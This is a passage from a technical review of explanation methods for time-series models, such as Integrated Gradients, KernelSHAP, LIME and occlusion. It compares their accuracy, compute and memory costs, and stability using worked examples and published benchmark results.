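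The baseline need not be zero. In one of their examples, a firm's spending abroad is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Both methods attribute 8.6 of the increase to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the end point would give 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5 instead of 86.

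Neural networks fall outside this class because they apply nonlinear functions to sums of many inputs, and the theorem does not limit how much the two methods can differ on them. The difference is sometimes small, as with (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), where IG gives 180 and 36 and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. The methods can also agree on a particular input even when the model is outside the class, as they do on model A.

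The evidence from trained networks is indirect. In Turbé and colleagues' results for the FordA engine recordings, IG scored almost as well as permutation sampling on the convolutional network and far worse on the Transformer. This is consistent with a gap that depends on the network, but the scores measure accuracy, not how similar the heatmaps were. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses IG to approximate Shapley values when there are too many variables to compute them directly. A shared target can explain why IG matches Shapley methods, but not why it beats KernelSHAP, unless KernelSHAP's estimates are also poor.

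LIME has a similar link to gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds random noise to the input instead of hiding parts of it. With enough samples, both methods approach the same scores. For model B with Gaussian noise of variance 1, those scores are 12 and 5, while the plain derivatives are 12 and 4. On all three datasets in the study, about 100 perturbations were enough for the two methods to agree, far fewer than the paper's proofs required. The result does not cover the usual LIME for time series, which masks whole segments.

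### Averaging along a path

Plain gradients and single-cell occlusion give both readings in model A a score of zero, while IG gives each 0.5. Exact IG cannot fail this way because completeness requires at least one cell to have a non-zero score whenever the output differs from the baseline output.

Saturation distorts a ranking only when it happens inside the network. When a classifier converts log-odds to a probability p, the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A confident prediction therefore has small derivatives, but they all shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A saturated unit inside the network reduces only the scores of the cells that feed it, so those cells fall in the ranking.

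The guarantee applies to the exact integral, but a numerical approximation can miss the part of the path where the output changes. With model A extended to 100 interchangeable readings, all equal to 1, the output reaches its maximum after 1% of the path, and each reading should score 0.01. IG with 50 steps, using the gradient at the end of each interval, takes its first gradient at 2%, after the output has stopped changing, and gives every reading zero. GradSHAP with 20 random points would do the same 82% of the time. A completeness check reveals the error because the scores add up to 0 instead of 1.

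Averaging can also hide a change in the direction of an input's effect. Potyka and colleagues describe an anomaly detector whose output rises as a reading moves away from zero in either direction. As the reading moves from −0.5 to 1, the output falls from 0.56 to 0.50 and then rises to 0.73. With −0.5 as the baseline, IG would report a single positive score of 0.17.

The saturation explanation for the benchmark results is conjecture, and some evidence is against it. Occlusion needed fewer cells than IG on three of the five datasets in Mercier and colleagues' restoration test. Jang and colleagues' TIMING, which moves only some of the readings at a time, did at least as well as IG in their main comparison. If moving all the readings together were IG's main advantage, TIMING should have done worse.

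### Signs and the design of the tests

Jang and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated IG because they removed many cells at once and let opposite effects cancel. The figures below are for the mortality data. The first column shows how many predictions stayed the same after removing the top 10% of cells, so lower is better. The second shows cumulative prediction difference (CPD), where higher is better. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are specialised methods for time series.

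| Method | Predictions unchanged | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| IG, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| IG, ranked by absolute score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

This effect has been measured on only one task, and it is narrower than one would expect from the argument. Even on the older test, IG ranked by absolute score did slightly better than ContraLSP and TimeX++, though cancellation did hide its advantage over Extrmask. Signs also cannot explain why IG beats LIME and KernelSHAP, because their scores are signed too.

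A serious objection to the newer tests is that a deletion test must replace the removed cells with some value, which may be the same one an explainer uses as its baseline. Suppose a risk score is 0.01 times the heart rate plus 0.1 times the lactate level. The patient has a heart rate of 90 and a lactate of 4, and the averages are 80 and 1.5.

| Replacement value | Change from replacing heart rate | Change from replacing lactate |
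|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.25 |

IG with a zero baseline produces the first row exactly and ranks heart rate first, while IG with the average as its baseline produces the second row exactly and ranks lactate first. A test that fills gaps with zeros will score the first explanation higher, and a test that fills them with averages will score the second higher. Neither explanation contains an error, and the test only detects whether the explanation represents absent values the same way the test does.

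In an additive model, no other ranking can beat one that shares the test's baseline, as in the loan test by Chen and colleagues.

Results on neural networks suggest that the problem extends beyond additive models. On Menadjiev and colleagues' artificial data, IG looked accurate only when the test used crude replacement values. Gradient methods had no clear lead in tests on planted signals, which don't involve replacing values. Ismail and colleagues found that no method was best overall, and LIME beat IG on both of Jang and colleagues' artificial datasets. Those datasets were small, which helps LIME, but the pattern is what one would expect if IG's success on real data were partly due to replacement values.

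However, LIME and KernelSHAP also need a value for hidden cells. When they use the same value as IG, they share its advantage, so the objection cannot explain why they do worse. Turbé and colleagues filled the hidden cells with random noise instead of a fixed baseline, and IG still beat KernelSHAP in all nine comparisons. When Jang and colleagues switched from zeros to averages, IG lost its small lead over GradSHAP, but both methods stayed ahead of the other general-purpose methods.

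Shared baselines could therefore easily determine which of two closely matched methods, such as IG and GradSHAP, scores higher. They also make comparisons with methods that generate realistic replacements hard to trust, but they seem unlikely to account for most of IG's lead over LIME.

### Models without useful gradients

IG does not apply to an ensemble of decision trees because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as it is for a model that sorts its inputs into buckets. Shapley values, however, take little compute for trees. Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values by tracking how each branch contributes to all the sets of features at once.

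TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that product is 80,000, regardless of how many feature subsets are possible. Users still have to choose how to treat absent features. One version fills them in from a reference dataset, and the other weights each branch by the share of training data that went down it.

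### Attention layers

Fan and colleagues found DeepLIFT erratic on networks with attention, where it did worse than random scores in three cases. They suspect self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a change in an earlier part. Suppose a network gives two hours equal attention and the content of each is 1, so the output is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1. Lowering the first hour's raw attention score by 1 changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, but the output is still 1. If the second weight had stayed at 0.5, the output would have fallen to 0.77. The added weight on the second hour hides the effect of attending less to the first, much as one reading in model A hides the loss of the other.

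This diagnosis is a conjecture, and Fan and colleagues' own results fit it poorly. They write that self-repair can mislead IG as well as DeepLIFT, but IG beat random scores in all nine pairs of network and task. GIM, a method designed to correct for self-repair, did worse than IG in eight of the nine pairs and worse than random scores in two. It ranked first only on a network without attention, where it is almost the same as gradient × input. Fan and colleagues suggest its benefits may appear only in much larger Transformers.

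A simpler explanation may be that products are overcounted, as they are when DeepLIFT is applied to gated networks. Comparing several product rules on the same attention network would help separate the two causes.

### Fading gradients and noisy maps

In a recurrent network, the derivative for an early reading is a product with one factor for each later step. If the factors are below 1, the product shrinks quickly. For example, if a network keeps 90% of its state at each step and adds the new reading, the first reading has a derivative of 0.007 after 47 more steps. That score is correct, because only 0.7% of that reading remains in the network's state.

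A fading gradient is misleading when the network's final state still depends on the early input. Suppose the first reading sets the state h, and each of ten later steps replaces h with tanh(2h), a curve that flattens near −1 and 1. First readings of 1 and −1 lead to final states of about 0.96 and −0.96, so the final state preserves the sign of the first reading. But the derivative of the final state with respect to the first reading, taken at a reading of 1, is only about 0.00000001.

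Even IG has trouble here, because nearly all of the change in output happens very close to the zero baseline. Its exact score is 0.96, but approximating it with fifty evenly spaced midpoints gives about 0.006. Occlusion gets 0.96 with one altered run.

This example is deliberately extreme, and the gates in LSTMs and GRUs were designed to limit fading. Jang and colleagues found that IG did well on a GRU, and Turbé and colleagues found that it did well on LSTMs. But Ismail and colleagues found that removing an LSTM's highest-scoring cells did little more damage than removing random ones. Fading gradients could be the reason, but that experiment does not isolate their effect.

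Gradient maps can also be noisy because a function can have steep slopes even when its value changes little. The function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its derivative at x = 1 is 6.6. IG from a zero baseline with 50 steps gives 1.08, close to the true change of 1.01, so averaging gradients along the path removes most of this noise.

Potyka and colleagues defend unstable gradients, arguing that researchers have seen the problem mainly with discrete inputs such as words and pixels, and that an explanation should be unstable where the model is. That is fair when the output itself jumps, but it does not justify the 6.6 above, which badly misstates the effect of any change large enough to matter.

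### Two models that agree on every real series

The two-step series from *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, introduced earlier, raises a harder question, because training says little about what a network should do when the usual relation between neighbouring readings breaks. Its readings always satisfy x₂ = δ · x₁. Call the two models C and D:

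C = β · x₂

D = β · x₂ + γ · (x₂ − δ · x₁)

The bracket is zero for every real series, so the models always agree on real data. For example, with β = 1 and γ = δ = 0.5, both models return 1 for a series with readings of 2 and 1. With a zero baseline, IG assigns the two readings scores of 0 and 1 under model C, but −0.5 and 1.5 under model D. Both models are linear, so KernelSHAP and occlusion give exactly the same scores as IG with that baseline and have the same problem.

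The paper averages the size of the first reading's score over many series. It also includes a third model, E = β · x₂ + γ · x₁, which does use the first reading. The data for this model has a noisy relation between the readings. Dynamask, in the last row, learns which cells it can blur without changing the prediction.

| Method | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the paper counts as correct | 0 | 0 | Above 0 |
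| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

FIT and WinIT avoid the disputed credit under model D, but they also miss the real effect under model E, and Dynamask barely detects it. Missing a real effect seems worse for an auditor than giving disputed credit. The paper also claims that Shapley values credit the first reading in a case like model C whether absent values are filled in marginally or conditionally, but its own KernelSHAP score of 0.00 contradicts this for marginal filling.

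The argument for a score of zero relies on two requirements. Models that agree on real data must get the same explanation, and an input must score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. When one reading determines the other exactly, both should score zero, because neither adds anything once the other is known. Neither reading would then explain the output. A model that used only the first reading, β · δ · x₁, would also agree with model C on all real data. The two models would therefore need the same explanation even though they use different readings.

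The alternative is to accept that 0.20 correctly describes the function. If the first reading is replaced with 0 and the second stays at 1, model C still returns 1 while model D returns 1.5. A faulty sensor could produce such a record, so a hospital would want to know which model it was using.

Chen and colleagues' distinction between explanations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data" applies to this dispute. They consider the first kind right for most uses. When the second kind matters, as in their search for the genes behind a drug response, changing the model may still work better than changing the explanation method. When they trained the gene model with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated genes, marginal Shapley values reflected the correlations better.

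A clinician can avoid part of the problem by adding up the scores of neighbouring hours. The scores of the two readings total 1 under both model C and model D, and only the split differs. Large scores of opposite sign on adjacent hours may therefore reflect how the network would behave on records that never occur. They may also reflect a real comparison between hours, which a network needs to make to respond to a sudden rise in lactate.

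## How much time and memory does each method need?

The time an explanation takes depends on how many times the method runs the model, how long each run takes, and how many runs the hardware can do at once. Gradient methods usually need far fewer runs than Shapley or perturbation methods, but each run takes more memory because it must store intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

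### Counting the runs

The table is for a series of 62 steps and 144 variables, or 8,928 cells, the size of the FaceDetection series in Mercier and colleagues' benchmark. In it, p is the number of pieces a method hides separately. In the "by cell" column, each cell is a piece. In the "by window" column, each variable is split into six windows of ten steps and one of two steps, making 1,008 pieces in total.

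| Method and settings | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total by cell | Total by window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSHAP, B = 20 baselines | B + 1 | B | 41 | 41 |
| GradSHAP, S = 20 random draws | S | S | 40 | 40 |
| Integrated Gradients, m = 50 steps | m | m | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion | p + 1 | 0 | 8,929 | 1,009 |
| LIME, S = 2p masked copies | S | 0 | 17,856 | 2,016 |
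| KernelSHAP, S = 2p masked copies | S + 2 | 0 | 17,858 | 2,018 |
| Permutation sampling, R = 10 orders | R(p + 1) | 0 | 89,290 | 10,090 |

The methods that use backward passes take the same number of runs in both columns, because each backward pass covers all the cells. Users who want window scores can add up the cell scores with almost no extra computation.

If a gradient takes three times as much compute as a forward pass, which is the upper end of the usual range, 50 steps of Integrated Gradients (IG) take as much compute as 150 forward passes. Occluding single cells then takes about 60 times as much compute as IG, and occluding the 1,008 windows takes about seven times as much.

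Larger pieces can reverse this ranking. If occlusion hides all 144 variables at a time step together, it needs only 63 forward passes, less than half of IG's computation. Ten-step windows that cover all the variables leave only seven pieces, so an exact Shapley calculation over all 128 subsets also takes less computation than IG, but it produces only seven scores, compared with 8,928 from IG. Overlapping windows lose most of the saving, because a ten-step window that moves one step at a time has 53 positions per variable, or 7,632 in total.

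The user chooses the number of masked copies for LIME and KernelSHAP. With the 200 copies that Fan and colleagues used, LIME would need only a third more computation than IG on this series. But 200 copies cannot determine 8,928 coefficients, so the table is based on two copies per piece. The regression also takes time and memory, because its equations form a square array with one row and one column per piece. For 8,928 cells, the array has about 80 million entries and takes 638 MB in double precision. Using the 1,008 windows instead of the cells cuts the model runs ninefold and the time to solve the equations about 700-fold, because the solving time grows with the cube of the number of pieces.

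Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation gives a default of 50 steps for IG, placed by Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This rule spaces the points unevenly and weights them so that a few are enough for a smooth curve. For model B, x₁² · x₂, two such points give the exact scores of 8 and 4, while evenly spaced midpoints only approach those scores as more are added. The rule helps less with real networks that use ReLUs, because ReLUs make the gradient jump along the path.

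Shapley methods can also reduce the number of model runs by skipping most combinations of pieces. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first trains a detector to find characteristic patterns, then uses the matching segments as the players in the Shapley calculation. To score each segment, it considers only combinations of segments connected to it, directly or through others. According to the paper, this reduces the computation per segment from order N! to order N, where N is the number of segments. The N! figure exaggerates the reduction, because an exact calculation needs one run per subset of segments, not one per ordering. The reduction is still large, but the scores can miss joint effects between segments that the method treats as unconnected, and the detector must be trained before the method can explain anything.

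### What has to stay in memory

The backward pass needs values from the forward pass to compute derivatives. For example, the derivative of x² is 2x, so the software must keep x until the backward pass. It therefore stores the activations of every layer and, in a recurrent network, of every time step.

These activations can be small. An LSTM with two layers of 64 units stores about six numbers per unit at each step, or about 48,000 numbers (0.2 MB) over 62 steps. A forward pass alone can discard each step's values once it has computed the next state, so it keeps only 256 numbers. Memory is unlikely to be a problem for either kind of method on a network of this size.

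Attention can require much more memory, because each attention head in a Transformer computes a weight for every pair of time steps. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, so a Transformer with six layers of eight heads computes 48 weights for each pair.

| Steps in the series | Attention weights | Memory for one series |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 184,512 | 0.7 MB |
| 1,000 | 48 million | 192 MB |
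| 2,000 | 192 million | 768 MB |

A backward pass needs the attention weights of all six layers, whereas a forward-only method needs only one layer's at a time. Some newer implementations recompute these weights in small blocks instead of storing them, which avoids most of the quadratic growth in memory. The computation still grows with the square of the sequence length.

Published comparisons of explainers for time series rarely report peak memory. The results from Mercier, Fan and their colleagues and from Kim and Park cover only runtime, so the best measurements here come from video. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) explained a video classifier that passes a state along the sequence instead of using attention. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, a prediction without an explanation used 0.51 GB of memory and took 37 milliseconds. The table shows what each explanation added.

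| Method, on video data | Forward and backward passes | Added memory | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM, a gradient method | 1 and 1 | 5.67 GB | 194 ms |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 and 16 | 5.47 GB | 2,017 ms |
| READ, keeping every layer's data | 1 and 0 | 3.47 GB | 125 ms |
| READ, releasing each layer's data after use | 1 and 0 | 0.06 GB | 172 ms |

IG used no more memory than Layer-CAM, although it made 16 times as many passes. It must have run the steps one at a time or in small batches, because running all 16 at once would have needed about 88 GB, far more than the card holds. IG's peak memory therefore depends on the number of steps it runs at once, not the total number.

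READ, which is designed for this kind of network, avoids the backward pass but still needed 3.47 GB when it kept the data from every layer until the end. Releasing each layer's data after use produced an identical heatmap with about a sixtieth of the memory, but took 38% longer. The memory figures are more reliable than the times, because the paper's text gives shorter times for the same network, including 0.99 seconds for IG.

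An explanation method can also add its own quadratic growth in memory. Trędowicz and colleagues calculated that another explainer for this type of network, which stores the influence of every position on every other, would need 56 GB per layer for 16 video frames and 225 GB for 32 frames, so they left it out of their tests.

### Trading memory for time

IG's steps are independent, so software can run them all at once or in smaller batches and add up the results. Suppose a network keeps 20 MB of activations for each series. Fifty steps then need 1 GB in a single batch, 200 MB in five batches of ten, or 20 MB one at a time. The attributions are the same apart from rounding. Larger batches are usually faster because a graphics processor handles many series in parallel, but once the processor is fully busy, increasing the batch size saves no more time.

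Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* says IG's memory use grows with the product of the numbers of steps, examples and features. That applies when all the inputs run in one batch. For the series with 8,928 cells, the inputs for 50 steps take only 1.8 MB, so most of the memory goes to the network's activations. Captum's internal batch-size setting limits how many of these inputs run together.

Occlusion, LIME and the sampled Shapley methods can also run their altered copies all at once or in batches. The 17,856 copies that LIME uses in the cell-by-cell example would take 638 MB in single precision before the network processed any of them. Running 100 at a time reduces this to 3.6 MB but takes 179 batches.

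*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of adding graphics processors (GPUs), each with 16 GB of memory, using one image of 224 × 224 pixels and a convolutional network called VGG19. It did not measure the effect of changing the batch size on a single GPU, but the principle is similar, because more GPUs can hold and process more copies at once.

| GPUs | Total memory available | IG, 2,990 steps | Feature ablation |
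|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 41.6 s | 140.4 s |
| 4 | 64 GB | 26.4 s | 38.4 s |
| 8 | 128 GB | 15.1 s | 22.0 s |

With eight GPUs, feature ablation ran 6.4 times as fast and IG 2.8 times as fast. Kokhlikyan and colleagues do not explain the difference. They do not say how many pieces of the image they ablated, and they ran IG with 2,990 steps, about 60 times Captum's default, so the results do not show which method is faster in normal use.

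When many copies run together, the number of runs can also exaggerate differences in time. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) used GPUs to explain a language model's scores for short texts. IG with 300 steps needed hundreds of passes and took 0.454 seconds per text, while DeepLIFT needed only a few passes and took 0.046 seconds, about a tenth as long. The difference in time was probably smaller than the difference in passes mainly because of parallel processing and fixed overhead, such as setting up each calculation.

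A variant called sequential IG took 4.66 seconds on the same texts because it follows a separate path for each word. Following a separate path for each cell of a time series would multiply IG's computation by the number of cells.

### Measured times on time series

Mercier and colleagues measured the time to explain one series from each of their six datasets, using a quad-core Intel Xeon processor, a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and 64 GB of RAM. The FaceDetection series, with 8,928 cells, took 41 times as long as the 150-cell Anomaly series. It also took four times as long as the other five series combined and has 3.9 times as many cells, so the total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

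They attribute the growth to methods that alter each feature separately, such as occlusion and feature ablation. Gradient methods depended much less on the size of the series. Mercier and colleagues considered permutation sampling and KernelSHAP almost impossible to use in real time, but rated LIME as fast. They ran LIME with its default settings, and the default number of masked copies can keep it fast on a large series but be too small to fit its coefficients well.

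Fan and colleagues estimated how long it would take to explain mortality predictions for all 137,778 patients in their dataset. They gave total times for KernelSHAP and LIME and described the other two methods relative to these. The IG row below is based on reading "36% faster" as 36% less time.

| Method | All patients | Each patient |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 300 hours | 7.8 s |
| LIME, 200 copies | 64 hours | 1.7 s |
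| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | about 41 hours | about 1.1 s |
| Gradient-weighted attention | about 3 hours | about 0.07 s |

These times fit the run counts well. LIME took about 8 milliseconds per masked copy and IG about 21 per step. That is 2.6 times as long, and a gradient usually takes two to three times as long as a plain run of the model. IG was therefore faster than LIME only because of the chosen settings. With 100 copies, LIME would have taken about 0.8 seconds, less than IG, but its explanations would probably have been less accurate.

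Fan and colleagues do not report how many copies KernelSHAP used or what hardware they ran it on. If KernelSHAP took as long per copy as LIME, its 7.8 seconds would correspond to about 940 copies, and it would have taken longer than LIME only because it used more copies.

They conclude that LIME and KernelSHAP are computationally infeasible for clinical time series, which seems too strong. They judged feasibility by whether a method can explain whole patient populations, and 300 hours is a serious obstacle for researchers who want to repeat the analysis for several models. But the work is easy to divide between machines, and a clinician who wants one explanation could wait eight seconds. The better argument against KernelSHAP is that IG was usually more faithful in their study and took less time.

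Jang and colleagues report that TIMING takes 0.04 seconds per patient on the MIMIC-III mortality data. TIMING modifies IG by holding random segments fixed. A direct implementation would compute a full IG path for each choice of segments, which would take 2,500 gradients for 50 choices and 50 steps. TIMING instead picks new random segments at each step of a single path, so it needs only 50 gradients.

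At 0.04 seconds each, 137,778 explanations would take about an hour and a half, compared with 41 hours for IG in Fan and colleagues' study. TIMING's procedure can't explain this difference, because it needs a gradient at every step, as IG does. Jang and colleagues used a single-layer GRU and different patient records, and the two studies may also have used different hardware and batch sizes. The methods therefore can't be ranked by comparing runtimes from different studies.

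Jang and colleagues leave methods that need training out of their timing comparison because training takes much longer than computing an explanation. Training time matters less if a user trains once and then explains thousands of series, but Dynamask learns a new mask for every series. Mercier and colleagues reduced its training from the default 1,000 rounds to 100 because the default would have taken ten times as long.

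### Equal budgets can hide unequal work

Kim and Park compared six Shapley methods on the same recurrent network with what they call matched model-query budgets. The table gives seconds per explanation at a budget of 50, averaged over 100 series. SequenceSHAP, which the earlier comparisons did not include, uses segments of time that all variables share.

| Method | Electricity transformer | Activity recognition | Heart traces | Share prices |
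|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.027 |
| TSHAP | 0.465 | 0.201 | 0.281 | 0.352 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 0.473 | 0.176 | 2.381 | 1.194 |
| WindowSHAP | 0.534 | 0.182 | 0.247 | 0.309 |
| SequenceSHAP | 0.764 | 0.584 | 3.002 | 1.660 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.001 | 0.281 | 29.721 | 2.813 |

KernelSHAP was the fastest method on all four datasets, even though it treats every cell as a player. Kim and Park's own method, GroupSegment-SHAP, has only about 24 players on the electricity-transformer data but took 18 times as long as KernelSHAP. Having fewer players, which Kim and Park credit for its efficiency, did not make it faster than KernelSHAP, though it was 3.4 times as fast as TimeSHAP on average across four budgets.

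The budget probably means different things for the two methods. KernelSHAP's budget is the number of masked copies, so a budget of 50 means about 50 model runs. GroupSegment-SHAP uses permutation sampling, and Kim and Park's analysis gives its number of model runs as the budget times the number of players. A budget of 50 would then mean 50 random orders and about 1,200 model runs.

The times at other budgets support this explanation. As the budget increased from 10 to 50 on the transformer data, GroupSegment-SHAP's time rose from 0.172 to 0.473 seconds, an increase of 7.5 milliseconds per unit of budget. KernelSHAP's rose from 0.006 to 0.026 seconds, an increase of 0.5 milliseconds per unit. If one unit meant one model run for both methods, these increases should have been much closer.

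Finding the players also takes time. GroupSegment-SHAP compares the data on either side of each possible cut and uses 50 random shuffles to judge whether a difference is large enough. Extrapolating its times to a budget of zero leaves about 0.1 seconds, and this search probably takes most of that. Grouping the variables takes more time, but the method normally does it only once, on the training data. When Kim and Park recomputed the groups for every time segment of each artificial series, the time per series rose from 0.13 to 0.23 seconds. The overlap with the planted cells improved only from 0.531 to 0.545, a difference smaller than the reported spread.

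Even within one method, fewer players did not always mean less time. GroupSegment-SHAP took almost seven times as long on the share prices as on the activity data, although the share prices had fewer players (an average of 12, compared with 36) and shorter series (20 steps, compared with 96). Kim and Park do not explain this result. It may reflect how long the search for segments took or some detail of the software.

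KernelSHAP was fast but less accurate, with the lowest deletion score of the six methods on all four datasets. Its fifty masked copies are too few to fit separate coefficients for hundreds or thousands of cells. KernelSHAP could have run about 950 copies in the 0.473 seconds that GroupSegment-SHAP took on the transformer data. Kim and Park did not test it with that many, so their results do not show which method would be more accurate given the same time.

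The way a method is coded can affect its running time more than any of these choices. Trędowicz and colleagues tested MambaLRP, a method that passes relevance scores back through the layers, and found that the published code took 19.8 seconds per video. Their own version, which applies the same rules using faster low-level routines, took 0.14 seconds.

A runtime is therefore hard to interpret without the sample budget and the accuracy it achieved. A useful comparison would run each method at several budgets and plot accuracy against time. Aghababaei and colleagues did part of this for IG on their text data. Between 50 and 1,000 steps, comprehensiveness and sufficiency hardly changed, but the error in the scores' total kept falling until about 300 steps. On those texts, a user who needed only a ranking of the words could have stopped at 50 steps, computing a sixth as many gradients as a user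 who also needed the scores to add up.

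## How stable are the explanations?

An explanation can be unstable in five ways. It can change when the same method runs twice on the same series, when the input changes slightly, or when the user picks another baseline. Its scores can jump between adjacent time steps, and it can disagree with the explanations other methods give. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the remedies differ. For example, taking more samples makes repeat runs agree, but the explanation still depends on the choice of baseline.

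### Running the same method twice

On model A, min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), each random draw of GradSHAP gives both readings a score of either 1 or 0, so it always misses the correct score of 0.5 by 0.5. The average of n draws therefore has a standard error of

0.5 / √n

Captum takes five draws by default, which gives an error of 0.22. About once in 32 runs, all five points fall in the second half and both readings score 0. Taking 20 draws reduces the error to 0.11. The SHAP library's version takes 200 by default, which reduces it to 0.035.

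Model A is a mild case, because both readings are wrong by the same amount. Their ranking survives, and the total is visibly off. The error is harder to notice when two readings matter on different parts of the path. Take

h(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 0.5) + max(x₂ − 0.5, 0), at the input (1, 1)

The output is 1, and each of the two readings should score 0.5, but each draw gives 1 to one reading and 0 to the other. With five draws, one reading therefore always ranks above the other, and a second run reverses their order half the time. The scores total exactly 1 in every run, so the gap between their total and the change in output, which Captum offers as a proxy for approximation error, would always be zero.

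KernelSHAP and LIME have a similar error because they fit their regressions to random masks. For model A, KernelSHAP's score for the first reading is the share of one-reading masks that keep that reading, so the standard error is again 0.5/√n for n random masks. Captum uses 25 masks by default, although its description of the setting gives 50. One of the 25 always keeps every reading and another keeps none, so only 23 are random and the standard error is 0.10. Permutation sampling also has a standard error of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of random orders.

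KernelSHAP can try every mask on a series of two readings, but a series from the FordA engine recordings has 500, so it has to sample masks at random. Even if the model were linear, the scores from two runs with 23 random masks each would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with each other and about 0.2 with the true scores.

Integrated Gradients (IG) with fixed steps, DeepLIFT, and occlusion with a fixed replacement value use no randomness, so they give the same explanation on every run, apart from rounding. The explanation can still be wrong. For example, IG with too few steps repeats the same error each time. Occlusion results vary between runs if the replacement values are random noise.

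### Repeat runs on tables and event logs

Two studies from 2026 ran LIME and KernelSHAP repeatedly on the same inputs. Neither used sensor data, so they are indirect evidence about time-series models.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, based on 12 tabular features. Between two runs on the same person, the score for age moved by a median of 0.09% of the total attribution with KernelSHAP and 0.44% with LIME. The rankings from two runs had a median correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. These results are good, but both methods had many samples for so few features. KernelSHAP used 1,500 masks, when 12 features have only 4,096 possible masks, and LIME used 5,000 altered copies.

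In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) tested the stability of explanations on event logs, which list the steps of a business or hospital process in order. They explained the predictions for 10 sequences from each of 22 datasets, using 10 random seeds. In each run, they added events in order of importance until the selected events were enough to guarantee the prediction. They then measured how similar the selected events were across runs, using an index that equals 1 when every run selects the same events.

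With a small neural network as the classifier, KernelSHAP's stability scores ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 on seven datasets with 10 to 26 kinds of event, but from 0.23 to 0.34 on three datasets with 319 to 396 kinds. It ran out of memory on the other 12 datasets. LIME averaged 0.67, and its stability fell as the sequences grew longer, with a rank correlation of −0.66. With a tree-based classifier that correlation was −0.16, so sequence length alone doesn't account for the differences in LIME's stability.

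The stability index inflates the scores of methods that select many events, because even two random selections will overlap heavily if each contains most of a sequence. On the three datasets where KernelSHAP scored below 0.35, LIME appears far more stable, with scores between 0.77 and 0.83, but it selected 76% to 89% of the events in a sequence, while KernelSHAP selected 11% to 20%.

### Small changes to the input

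Maximum sensitivity measures how far an explanation moves when the input barely does:

maximum sensitivity = largest value, over all altered copies x̃, of ‖A(x̃) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖

Here A(x) is the table of scores, and the double bars mean size, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A value of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the change was as large as the original explanation. Two unrelated explanations of equal size give a value of about 1.4. By default, Captum makes 10 copies and changes each cell by up to 0.02. Quantus, another library, makes 200 copies and changes each cell by up to 0.2, so their default results are not comparable.

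Mercier and colleagues measured sensitivity on one series from each of their six datasets.

| Method | Random draws | FordA | Range over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | No | 0.025 | 0.017–0.065 |
| Feature ablation | No | 0.046 | 0.035–0.058 |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.091 | 0.042–0.209 |
| Permutation sampling | Yes | 0.554 | 0.185–0.913 |
| LIME | Yes | 0.697 | 0.141–1.561 |
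| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.888 | 0.216–1.091 |
| GradSHAP | Yes | 1.037 | 0.661–1.037 |

On every dataset, each of the four methods that draw at random was less stable than each of the three that do not. This division fits the figures better than their conclusion that perturbation methods are the most robust. GradSHAP and IG give the clearest comparison because, with a baseline of zero and no added noise, they estimate the same quantity. If that quantity changes by 9% on the FordA series, most of GradSHAP's 104% change must have another source.

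### Why another study found GradSHAP stable

Pandey and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GradSHAP. They set between 5% and 25% of the steps in a user's history to zero, recomputed the attributions, and correlated the new scores with the old ones at the unchanged steps. The scores from GradSHAP, IG and DeepSHAP changed least. Those from KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT changed more on the video histories, though no method lost more than 25%.

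The size of the disturbance cannot explain the conflict. Deleting a quarter of a history is a much bigger change than adding slight noise, so it should have made GradSHAP look worse.

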